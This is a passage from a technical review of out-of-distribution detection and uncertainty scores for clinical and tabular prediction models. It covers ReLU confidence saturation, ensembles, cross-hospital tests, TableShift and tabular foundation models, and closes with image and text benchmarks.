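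Multiplying a feature doesn't change its missing values, because Ulmer and colleagues filled them in with the column's mean, which is zero after standardisation. If multiplication leaves a share m of the records unchanged, and a detector ranks all the other multiplied records above every original record, its AUROC is 1 − m/2. With 20% unchanged, even this detector reaches only 0.90.

### More extreme values, lower uncertainty

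A good uncertainty score should increase with the factor. On eICU, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that MSP did the opposite on two of their three architectures. These are the AUROCs for some of their detectors:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, MLP | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| MSP, ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| MSP, transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
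| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

At a factor of 1,000, the MLP is more confident about the altered record in about 86% of pairs. The pattern is similar on MIMIC-IV, where the AUROC of MSP on the MLP falls from 0.457 to 0.218.

The distance and density scores mostly behave as intended. The approximation used earlier for height, with about 590 independent columns, predicts an AUROC of about 0.79 for squared distance at a factor of 10, close to the autoencoder's 0.805. At a factor of 1,000 it predicts more than 0.99, but the observed values level off around 0.90. One possible reason is that some columns contain mostly values at or near zero, so multiplying them hardly changes them. One density model, a variational autoencoder designed for mixed numerical and categorical data, stays at an AUROC of 0.50 for every factor.

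The two 2020 studies had already found this reversal. Ulmer and colleagues found that the AUROC of most predictive models fell far below 0.5 as the factor grew. The exceptions were the anchored ensemble, Bayes-by-Backprop and the two density models. Meijerink and colleagues found that ensembles became more certain about altered records, while their variational autoencoder became less certain. They always found confident regions far from the data, even when they tried more flexible models and smaller training sets.

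### Why the probability saturates

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and applies a linear formula in each. If one feature keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the input moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. The input therefore eventually stays in one region, where the logit (the log-odds of death) is a constant plus a slope times the feature.

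Suppose the logit is 0.5 + 0.3x, where x is a standardised feature. The last column below shows how many training standard deviations (0.3) the logit is from its training mean (0.5).

| x | Logit | Predicted risk | Entropy | Distance of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.89 bits | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.19 bits | 10 |
| 100 | 30.5 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00 bits | 100 |

As the logit grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 and the entropy goes to zero. The entropy also goes to zero in the other direction. At x = −100, the logit is −29.5 and the model predicts survival with a probability of almost 1.

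Uncertainty can rise before it falls as the factor grows. Most patients survive, so a typical logit is negative. With a logit of −2.5 + 0.3x, the risk is 10% at x = 1 and 62% at x = 10, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.96 bits. By x = 100, the entropy is almost zero. This may be why the AUROCs are only slightly below 0.5 at a factor of 10 and the clear reversal appears only at larger factors.

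The table also shows why a distance score can succeed with the same network. The growth that drives the probability to 1 also moves the network's internal values farther from those of the training patients. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, restates an earlier theorem that if a density model is applied to the outputs of a ReLU network, the density goes to zero for almost any input as the input is scaled up. The theorem requires the rows of the network's final linear formula to be independent, so that the outputs don't duplicate each other. This fits the ResNet results, where the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rises from 0.744 to 0.913 while that of MSP falls sharply.

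### The theorem and its exceptions

Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a ReLU classifier becomes fully confident in one class when all its inputs are scaled up together. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended this to a single feature and to several uncertainty scores. Their theorem covers one or more ReLU networks. In the region that network k finally enters, its logits are

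f⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = V⁽ᵏ⁾x + a⁽ᵏ⁾

where V⁽ᵏ⁾ has one row per class and one column per feature. The theorem assumes that none of these matrices contains a zero, which means that every logit responds to every feature in that region. It concludes that MSP, the variance across networks, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as the multiplier goes to infinity.

The fixed value need not be low, but for a single network, Ulmer and Cinà prove the stronger result that the probability of one class converges to 1. This result also assumes that the multiplied feature's column has no duplicate entries, because if two logits grow at the same rate, the odds between their classes don't change. The feature's starting value must also be nonzero.

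The no-zeros assumption fails when a feature has no effect on the network's output in the final region, for example because the decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to be rare. In one of their two-dimensional examples, about 6% of the plotted points had a matrix with a zero entry. The theorem also doesn't cover categorical features, which have no meaningful limit. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether it extends to GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

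None of this depends on how the network was trained. Rocha and colleagues stress that the division into regions describes what an architecture can represent, whereas the 2020 extrapolation theorem describes what gradient descent converges to. More data from the same patients could therefore change the slopes but would not remove the saturation.

In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) apply the argument to time, a feature that keeps growing. Their models learn from brain scans taken in 2005–2008 and predict the stage of disease from scans taken up to 17 years later. In their proof, features that stay fixed add a constant to each neuron in the first layer, so they act like part of its bias, and the rest is a smaller network whose inputs are all scaled. Their result is slightly too general as stated, because a network that ignores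 time won't become more confident as time passes. The result holds only if the classes have different slopes on the scaled features.

### When an ensemble helps

Far from the data, each member of an ensemble predicts a risk close to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its slope. Averaging then amounts to counting votes. With five members, the scores converge to these values:

| Members predicting death | Mean risk | Entropy | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
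|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.40 | 0.72 bits |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.49 | 0.97 bits |

If the slopes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the members predict different rates of increase in risk, but all their predicted probabilities of death approach 1 and every uncertainty score goes to zero. If the first slope is −0.1 instead, the ensemble ends up in the second row. In the limit, only differences in the signs of the slopes affect the scores.

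Ensemble members trained on the same patients will probably agree on the sign for a feature clearly related to death, such as the coma score, and are more likely to disagree about features that hardly matter. An ordinary ensemble may therefore be worst at catching errors in the measurements that influence its predictions most.

This helps to explain the two exceptions in *Trust Issues*. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchored ensemble did well because its members are more diverse. Some members could then keep slopes of opposite sign. The anchored ensemble predicted death on the Boston records almost as well as the ordinary ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.847. Bayes-by-Backprop reached only 0.628, and Ulmer and colleagues attribute its diversity to underfitting. Its uncertainty about extreme values was partly a result of how little it had learned from the ordinary data.

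Ulmer and Cinà saw the same contrast on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons. An ordinary ensemble and MC dropout produced large, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent with the anchored ensemble. The theorem still applies to a diverse ensemble, but the fixed value of its uncertainty can be high.

Hoffmann and Klein get diversity with less computation by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. They approximate the distribution of these weights with a normal distribution around the trained values and average the predictions over many draws. In the earlier example, suppose the slope of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.2. The slope is then positive in 93% of draws, so the predicted risk converges to 0.93 instead of 1 as x grows. The entropy converges to 0.35 bits, which is above zero but well below the 0.89 bits at x = 1. The method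 limits overconfidence, but it doesn't make an extreme value look more uncertain than an ordinary one.

They report substantially better long-term predictions with this method, but the evidence is limited. They had only 103 observations in the later test periods, and they chose the prior variance partly with a small fraction of out-of-sample data. A hospital couldn't choose it this way if it didn't know which shift was coming.

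### Transformers and tabular foundation models

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the transformer avoids the reversal because of its attention mechanism, but normalisation may be a more direct explanation. The FT-Transformer rescales each patient's internal representation just before the output layer. This keeps the logit bounded however large an input becomes, so the theorem doesn't apply. The ResNet uses batch normalisation, which applies a fixed linear formula after training and so doesn't prevent the logit from growing.

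A bounded logit doesn't guarantee a useful score. MSP on the transformer was no better than chance when the feature was multiplied by 10, and on MIMIC-IV its AUROC was still 0.496 when the feature was multiplied by 100. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the transformer's confidence fell in some directions away from the data but rose in others.

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of transformer. Developers pretrain them on many tables, mostly synthetic ones. To predict labels for a new table, the models take its training rows as input and need no further training. The best-known family is TabPFN. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), its first version was designed for at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical features. The intensive-care tables would have been far too large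 for that version. Later versions can handle larger tables.

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, explain that TabPFN's uncertainty depends closely on the synthetic tables used to train it. Later versions include tables with outliers and missing values, which might make the model less confident when an entry is corrupted. The paper's experiments don't test this, or any values far beyond the training range. They compare TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes on regression problems, and neither method is consistently better.

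In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested four foundation models on 112 classification datasets. They converted each prediction into a set of plausible labels, built to contain the true label 90% of the time overall. To check whether small, confident sets were wrong too often, they grouped the sets by size and recorded the lowest coverage (the share of sets containing the true label) in any group. The foundation models predicted labels best, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89, against 0.86 for boosted trees. But their lowest coverage averaged 0.49 to 0.52, against 0.53 to 0.54 for the trees, a small gap compared with the variation between datasets. On 20 noisy synthetic datasets the gap was much larger, with 0.61 for the foundation models and 0.84 for the trees.

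These models can therefore be overconfident even on familiar data. De Melo Costa and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work, so their results don't show whether confidence also grows with distance from the training data, as it does in an MLP.

### Should an extreme value give an extreme prediction?

Meijerink and colleagues point out that the networks' behaviour could be reasonable. If a model has learned that risk increases with body temperature, predicting an extremely high risk at 100 °C makes sense, even though no patient can have that temperature. They see this tendency to generalise as both a strength and a limitation.

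The argument works for real extreme values but not for typing errors. A model that has seen few patients with a temperature of 42 °C should still be fairly sure that they are in danger. But if a nurse enters 370 instead of 37.0, the patient's chance of survival hasn't changed, and a prediction of certain death is wrong. Extrapolation can also fail for real values. A model that has learned only that risk rises with temperature would predict a very low risk at 28 °C, although severe hypothermia is life-threatening.

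Meijerink and colleagues also note that a hospital could deal with abnormal values during preprocessing, which seems like the better solution for extreme errors. A simple range check might even detect these errors better than a distance score. With 590 independent, normally distributed columns, scoring each record by its most extreme value would give an AUROC of about 0.87 at a factor of 10, compared with 0.79 for squared distance, because the other columns add less noise to that score.

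### Corrupted entries and new populations

The multiplication test mimics some real errors, such as recording blood glucose in mg/dL instead of mmol/L, which multiplies the value by 18. The results show that a hospital shouldn't rely on a ReLU classifier's uncertainty to catch such mistakes, and that low uncertainty is no evidence that a record is valid.

The test is somewhat artificial even as a model of data corruption, because it alters only one of the 42 columns of summary statistics for each measurement. A faulty thermometer would usually change the minimum, mean and maximum together, whereas the altered records can have a mean temperature above the maximum. This might make them easier or harder to detect than real errors.

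The test is much worse at simulating a change of population. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe a larger factor as gradually turning near-OOD records into far-OOD ones. But new patients tend to have new combinations of values, often all within the normal range, so they don't resemble records with one feature multiplied by a small factor. The theorem covers the limit far outside that range, so it doesn't predict whether uncertainty will be higher or lower for such patients.

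The two designs therefore give different results. On eICU, the local outlier factor has an AUROC of 0.905 when a column is multiplied by 1,000 but 0.495 for the split on age. On MIMIC-IV, MSP on the MLP does better on the care-unit split, with an AUROC of 0.660, than at a factor of 1,000, where its AUROC is 0.218. The anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop did comparatively well on multiplied features but failed to recognise any of the adult patient groups that Ulmer and colleagues left out of training.

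## Tests on separately collected domains

Two of the intensive-care studies tested detection of data from other hospitals by training on one database and using another as OOD data. Several detectors that had been close to random on splits by age or sex separated the two databases almost perfectly, but some uncertainty scores were almost always higher for in-distribution data than for OOD data.

### One hospital database against another

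Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on eICU with MIMIC-IV as OOD data, then swapped the two. In both tests they kept only the variables that the databases share. These are the AUROCs for some of their detectors:

| Detector | Trained on eICU | Trained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 |
| Probabilistic principal component analysis | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.965 | 0.992 |
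| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.874 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| MSP, MLP | 0.512 | 0.134 |
| MSP, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.195 |
| MSP, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 |

The autoencoder separates the two databases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, although its AUROC on the age split in eICU was 0.50. By the ceiling formula, an AUROC this high requires a total variation distance of at least 0.94, so very few records in one database could plausibly have come from the other.

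MSP does much worse. After training on MIMIC-IV, the MLP is more confident about the unfamiliar patient in about 87% of pairs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, and suggest that training on eICU reduces it because data from eICU's many hospitals are more diverse. Case mix may contribute too. In their cohorts, 12.57% of MIMIC-IV patients died, compared with 6.77% of eICU patients, so a model that predicts this lower risk should be more confident about eICU patients.

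Case mix can't fully explain these results, though. The MLP's two AUROCs add up to 0.65, but they would add up to 1 if its score reflected only risk. The transformer's MSP passes the reversal check, with AUROCs above 0.5 in both directions.

Ulmer and colleagues ran the same kind of test with MIMIC-III and eICU. The two databases barely overlap in a two-dimensional plot, and the density models were again the best detectors, whichever database they were trained on. The anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop stood out among the predictive models trained on MIMIC-III, but not among those trained on eICU. Ulmer and colleagues therefore attribute the two models' success to chance in the training data and the weights.

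Although the two databases look very different, the mortality models transferred well between them. A single neural network trained on one database and tested on the other predicted death with an AUROC of 0.87 in both directions. On test patients from the database it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.847 for MIMIC-III and 0.842 for eICU. Logistic regression also transferred well, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the predicted probabilities could still be consistently too high or too low. Ulmer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models did not transfer between hospitals.

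### Detecting the database instead of the patients

Deaths in the two intensive-care populations follow similar, predictable patterns, so it is more likely that the hospitals record similar patients differently than that the patients have almost nothing in common. A detector can then reach an AUROC near 1 by picking up differences in recording conventions, without detecting anything unusual about the patients.

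The inputs in both studies make this easy because they include how many times staff or monitors recorded each measurement. In *Trust Issues*, 98 of the 588 inputs are such counts (14 measurements in seven time windows). Suppose one database stores a heart rate every hour and the other every five minutes. Over 48 hours, a patient has 48 readings in the first and 576 in the second. If the count has a standard deviation of 10 in the first database, patients from the second are about 53 standard deviations from the first database's mean. This column adds about 2,800 to their squared distance, compared with 4 for a man's height in the earlier example.

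Removing the counts wouldn't be enough, because the other statistics depend on them. The highest of 576 readings tends to be higher than the highest of 48, even for the same patient. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for 576 readings and 2.2 for 48.

Matched columns can also contain different measurements. Ulmer and colleagues match "Diastolic blood pressure" in MIMIC-III with "Invasive BP Diastolic" in eICU. Invasive readings come from a catheter in an artery, which not every patient has. If patients without a catheter have no value, the preprocessing fills in the column mean, and a detector can learn to recognise this repeated value.

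Neither study measures how much of its result comes from differences in how the data were recorded. One could check by reducing all readings to one per hour before computing the statistics, or by using SHAP to see which columns drive the novelty scores. A better test would be to hold out some of the hospitals within eICU, which stores many hospitals' records in a common format. If the autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.97 to around 0.55 in that test, differences in format would probably explain most of its success across databases.

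A change in how data is recorded still changes the model's inputs, and it can make predictions wrong. Nurses may measure sicker patients more often, so a model can learn to associate frequent readings with high risk and then overestimate the risk of every patient in a hospital with automatic monitors. But flagging every patient in the new hospital as out-of-distribution isn't much use, because the staff already know that the model was trained elsewhere. They need to know which patients the model is likely to be wrong about.

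### What makes a split natural

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected a wider range of domains in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. TableShift contains 15 binary prediction tasks from public data on health, finance, education, public policy and voting. Each record has a domain d, and P_d is the distribution of records in that domain. The training and test distributions are mixtures of domains with different weights q:

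P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d, summed over the domains d

A domain held out of training has a training weight of zero. In the Voting task, for example, a model uses survey answers from 1948 to 2020 to predict whether someone voted in a US presidential election. The domains are regions of the country, and the held-out domain is the South. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* reports 37,548 people in the training set, 4,693 in the validation set, 4,694 in the ID test set and 23,103 Southerners in the OOD test set.

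This is the same procedure as a split on age, with region as the variable. All 15 tasks split on a single variable. For eight of them, the table shows how much the accuracy of the best tuned boosted-tree model changes from the ID to the OOD test set. Gardner and colleagues call this change the shift gap.

| What the model predicts | Split variable | Shift gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
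| Repayment of a home-equity credit line (HELOC) | Risk estimate by a third party | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance type | −6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.1 |
| High blood pressure | Body-mass-index category | −4.4 |
| Voting | Region | −2.6 |
| Income | Region | −1.3 |

Whether a split is natural depends on what the variable stands for, not on how many variables the split uses. The name of a hospital is also just one column. A school or region stands for everything that differs between places, including things nobody measured, such as how teachers explain a topic or how easy it is to register to vote. Body mass index describes one person, and people on both sides of the threshold may visit the same clinic and answer the same questionnaire.

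By this standard, only four of the 15 splits are clearly natural: the one on schools and three on regions. Some others are borderline. Insurance type, for instance, describes a patient but may also determine which hospital or treatment the patient gets. The HELOC split is the furthest from natural because it divides borrowers by a risk estimate meant to predict whether they repay, which almost guarantees that the two groups repay at different rates.

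A natural split doesn't always produce a large loss of accuracy. The split by school has the largest gap, but the three splits by region have gaps of only 1.3 to 2.6 points. TableShift also can't show how often such shifts reduce accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned models had a statistically significant gap.

The accuracy gap alone is weak evidence that the model has learned something wrong. Across 19 types of model, the size of the gap correlates at about 0.7 with the change in label proportions. In the invented example of low-risk and high-risk patients, every predicted risk is correct and below 50%, so the model always predicts survival. Its accuracy still falls from 88% in the ID group to 77.5% in the sicker group, a gap of −10.5 points. Gardner and colleagues also tried methods designed to make models robust to new domains. These methods shrank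 the gaps mostly by lowering ID accuracy, and no method consistently beat boosted trees.

### Foundation models on TableShift

The 2026 evaluation that describes the Voting data tested whether tabular foundation models perform better. It covered nine models: four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and one each of Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. Each ran with its default settings and used the training rows as context. The evaluation measured their AUROC for predicting the label.

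| Task | Split variable | ID performance | Loss on the OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Region | 0.88–0.90, except Mitra | Smallest |
| HELOC | Risk estimate by a third party | 0.70–0.74 | Intermediate |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | Highest for TabPFN 2 and 3 | Largest |

TabFM and LimiX have no results on Voting because running them on such a large table would have taken too many resources. The paper reports losses of 0.003 to 0.060 and finds that models that perform better on ID data usually perform better on OOD data too, as Gardner and colleagues had found for older models.

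Its stronger claims need some caution. The paper concludes that every model gets worse under every shift, but reports that a few did slightly better on OOD data. The ID test set for HELOC has only 278 people, so an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of at least 0.03, about as large as many of the differences. The comparison of models pretrained on real and synthetic tables is also unclear, because the paper lists TabFM under real data but describes its training data as synthetic.

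On HELOC, the boosted trees lost 22.6 points of accuracy, but the foundation models lost only a moderate amount of AUROC. Part of this gap may come from the choice of measure, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportions of the labels.

All these figures measure how much worse the predictions get, not whether the model's uncertainty reveals the new domain. A foundation model's performance could drop by 0.06 on poorer children without any change in its confidence, or its confidence could fall on Southern voters even though its performance did not.

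### When a new domain should not raise the alarm

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured how the confidence of foundation models changes in new domains. They study tables in which many rows belong to the same entity, such as a person, a seller or a course. A random split puts some of an entity's rows in the training context and others in the test set. An entity split puts all of an entity's rows in one or the other, so every test row comes from an entity that the model hasn't seen. For tables ordered by time, they treat each block of time as an entity.

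In their task, which reverses the usual aim of the hospital tests, a row is OOD if it belongs to an unknown class. A row from a new seller in a known product category is ID, and the detector should accept it. Wu and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks such as the one by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, which treat a new patient group as OOD.

To test detectors, they remove one small class from the context and use its rows as OOD data. They then compute the AUROC twice with the same OOD rows, first with ID rows from familiar entities and then with ID rows from new ones. If the AUROC falls, the detector is confusing new entities with unknown classes. For MSP it fell by these amounts, in hundredths of AUROC:

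| Model | Type | Loss with new entities |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | Foundation model | 8.5 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 8.6 |
| TabDPT | Foundation model | 9.2 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 5.1 |
| TabM | Neural network trained on the table | 2.1 |

The foundation models lose the most, but the averages depend heavily on one table of data on mice, where the loss was 37.7. The second-largest loss was 10.2.

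In a table of gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar people, 0.76 for an unknown gesture and 0.51 for known gestures by new people. Wu and colleagues count the lower confidence on new people than on the unknown gesture as a failure, but it would be a success for someone who wants to detect new domains. MSP would probably have detected new people well on this table.

Wu and colleagues also report S, the probability that a score ranks a row from a new entity above one from a familiar entity, which is the AUROC for detecting a new domain. For nearest-neighbour distance on six tables, S differs from 0.5 by an average of 0.14. If S were above 0.5 on every table, the average AUROC would be 0.64. That would be higher than the typical result on a feature-based split, but far below the results for one hospital database against another.

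To explain why confidence falls, they analyse a simplified model in which each context row votes for its own label with a weight β that shrinks with its distance from x:

p(y | x) = (α π_y + Σ β_i 1[y_i = y]) / (α + Σ β_i), summed over the context rows i

Here π_y is the prior probability of class y and α is the weight of the prior. Suppose there are three equally likely classes, α is 1, and all nearby rows belong to the first class. If their weights add up to 9, the model gives that class a probability of 0.93. As the new row moves farther away and the total weight falls to 1 and then 0.1, the probability falls to 0.67 and then 0.39, close to the prior of one third. A ReLU network's confidence instead eventually rises to 1 as the row moves away.

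Real foundation models follow this pattern only sometimes, so their confidence isn't a dependable measure of distance either. On a table of fetal heart recordings, TabPFN's confidence fell with distance more steeply than that of the trained models. But on three other tables, rows far from the context got higher confidence, and MSP detected unknown classes with an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.23.

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, also called CCD, learns how new entities usually score:

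1. Divide the entities in the context into up to five groups.
2. Remove one group from the context and score its rows using the rest. Repeat this for each group, so that every row gets the score it would have had as a new entity.
3. Compare each test row with these reference scores instead of with the scores of familiar rows.
4. Combine three distances, giving less weight to those that react most strongly to new entities.
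5. Add the model's confidence, weighted by the share of removed rows that the model still predicted with a probability above 0.9.

Suppose a row's distance exceeds that of 97.5% of familiar rows but only 70% of the removed rows. These percentiles correspond to standard normal scores of 1.96 and 0.52, so the row looks suspicious compared with familiar rows but ordinary for a new entity. Making both comparisons takes little compute with a foundation model, because changing the context doesn't require retraining.

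On 14 tables whose test sets contained only new entities, CCD detected unknown classes with an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.566 for MSP and 0.744 for a nearest-neighbour distance tuned to ignore new entities. It beat the tuned distance on 12 of the 14 tables. Its lead of 0.069 over the best detector from earlier work, a density model built from TabPFN, was not statistically significant. Its false-positive rate averaged 50% at a true-positive rate of 95%, and on its worst table it was no better than chance.

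The calibration assumes that future entities differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other. This seems reasonable for sellers in a large marketplace. It is riskier for a model trained on three similar hospitals and moved to a fourth with different equipment, because holding out one of the three doesn't show how data from the fourth would score.

### Images from a new source

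Image researchers also disagree about whether to flag new domains, and they have more datasets to test on. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on four shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classes stay the same in all four. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, GenImage contains AI-generated pictures, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renderings, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage.

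| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| DisCoPatch (supervised) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On the two sets closest to ImageNet, most detectors that work on an already trained classifier have AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59. On ImageNet-C, most are around 0.74 to 0.76. The methods differ more on ImageNet-R, where the best distance-based detectors reach 0.86 to 0.87.

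ImageNet-V2 is the closest equivalent to data from a second hospital, since different people collected it at a different time. But the same kinds of distance score that separated eICU from MIMIC-IV almost perfectly do little better than chance at separating ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet. The people who built ImageNet-V2 deliberately copied the original procedure, whereas the two hospital databases were developed independently. We therefore can't predict how detectable a domain will be just from knowing that it was collected separately.

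Overlap between the original and shifted data can't explain the poor results on ImageNet-V2. DisCoPatch, which is trained on both kinds of data, reaches an AUROC of 0.91, so the total variation distance between them must be at least 0.57. But DisCoPatch does worse than the simple distances on ImageNet-R, so supervision doesn't help with every shift.

Gabetni and colleagues propose a compromise that uses known original images and an unlabelled pool of original and shifted ones. Their method labels the pool images nearest to the known originals as original and those farthest away as shifted. It then gradually extends both labels to similar images and trains a classifier on the labelled images. The method reaches an average AUROC of 0.98 on ImageNet-V2 and GenImage.

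A hospital could do something similar, because it accumulates unlabelled records from the new domain as soon as it starts using the model. A detector trained with these records can estimate the part of the density ratio that one trained only on old patients can't. But the resulting detector is specific to the shift it was trained on. When Gabetni and colleagues trained theirs on one shifted dataset and tested it on the other three, its average AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.81.

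With medical images, researchers can separate a change of equipment from a change of content. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) do this in *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark of 24 detectors on 14 datasets. For one test, they train a classifier to distinguish brain scans of healthy people from scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, and withhold all the scans from one model of Siemens scanner. The withheld scans show the same two conditions, so Gutbrod and colleagues call them covariate-shifted ID data. Brain scans with strokes or tumours count as near-OOD, and scans of the heart or abdomen as far-OOD.

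Some earlier benchmarks count scans from a new device as ID data, which rewards a detector for ignoring the device. Gutbrod and colleagues argue for testing whether detectors can tell these scans from the ID data, because hospitals often have too little data to train a model that works on every scanner. Wu and colleagues want the opposite for new sellers. Both positions make sense if the model's predictions usually remain good for a new seller but not for a new scanner.

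*OpenMIBOOD* decides what counts as near-OOD partly by expected performance. It includes CT scans of people from the same study as the MRI scans, with the same two diagnoses, but counts them as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI would probably fail on them. If it had used only the labels, the CT scans would be in the same category as scans from the withheld Siemens device.

### Do the two kinds of split rank detectors alike?

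Researchers often use feature-based splits because they have no data from a second hospital to test on. These splits work best as a substitute if the detector that scores highest on them would also score highest on data from a second hospital. No study seems to have tested this directly, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the same detectors on both kinds of test, so their results allow a rough check.

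The table below uses 13 of their detectors: the seven density models, plus MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on each of the three networks. For each training database, it gives the rank correlation between the AUROCs on a feature-based split and those on the other database. A value of 1 means both tests rank the detectors in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Feature-based split (ID group) | Rank correlation with the cross-database test |
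|---|---|
| eICU, white patients | 0.84 |
| eICU, over 70 | 0.69 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 0.59 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiac vascular unit | 0.46 |

All four correlations are positive, so the feature-based splits give some indication of the cross-database ranking. On eICU, much of the agreement comes from MSP, which does badly on both kinds of test. A single split can still be misleading. The normalising flow ranks last on the cardiac unit, with an AUROC of 0.318, but reaches 0.874 when the same database is the training data and eICU is OOD, and 1.000 when the two databases are swapped.

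The rankings from two feature-based splits can be even less similar. The rank correlation between the split with white patients as ID and the split on the cardiac unit is −0.13. Wu and colleagues likewise found that replacing familiar entities with new ones changed the ranking of eight detectors.

This check covers only one pair of databases, which may differ mostly in how the data were recorded. The correlations could therefore reflect how well results on a split predict a detector's ability to recognise a data format. A better study would hold out each of eICU's larger hospitals in turn, run the same detectors on splits by age, sex and care unit within the remaining hospitals, and compare the detectors' rankings.

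## Recognising a new domain and predicting errors in it

A patient from a new domain can be easy to predict, and a patient from a familiar one can be impossible to predict with any confidence. An alarm for new domains and an alarm for errors should therefore flag different patients. If a patient's true risk of death is p and the model predicts q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

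Even a perfect prediction leaves the p(1 − p) part, while a better model could avoid the (p − q)² part. Here are three invented patients:

| Patient | True risk | Predicted risk | Entropy | Unavoidable error | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.25 | 0 |
| New and easy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0.02 | 0 |
| New and misjudged | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.24 | 0.12 |

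Entropy is highest for the familiar patient, whose prediction no model could improve. Entropy is low for both new patients, although the model badly underestimates the risk of one of them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no better formula can fix this. A classifier's uncertainty reflects doubt about which known label applies, and distance in its feature space reflects how unusual the network's representation of an input is. Neither is the probability that the input comes from another distribution. For example, a network trained only to separate cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck.

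### New inputs with ordinary uncertainty

Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network classified the familiar images with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

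Uncertainty can also be high for familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and networks are much less certain about them than about other photographs. When the familiar images were limited to these photographs, the uncertainty scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of around 0.6. Conversely, ImageNet networks were about as confident on close-ups of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as on ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images also accepts 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

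The experiment closest to a change of domain uses text. BART, a language model, classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar text was 96%. The new sentence pairs came from image captions. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs accepted 95% to 96% of the new ones, so the scores failed to detect the new source. But the captions dataset uses the same three labels, and the comparison doesn't include BART's accuracy on it. If BART labels the new pairs correctly, its confidence is justified and flagging them would have been unhelpful.

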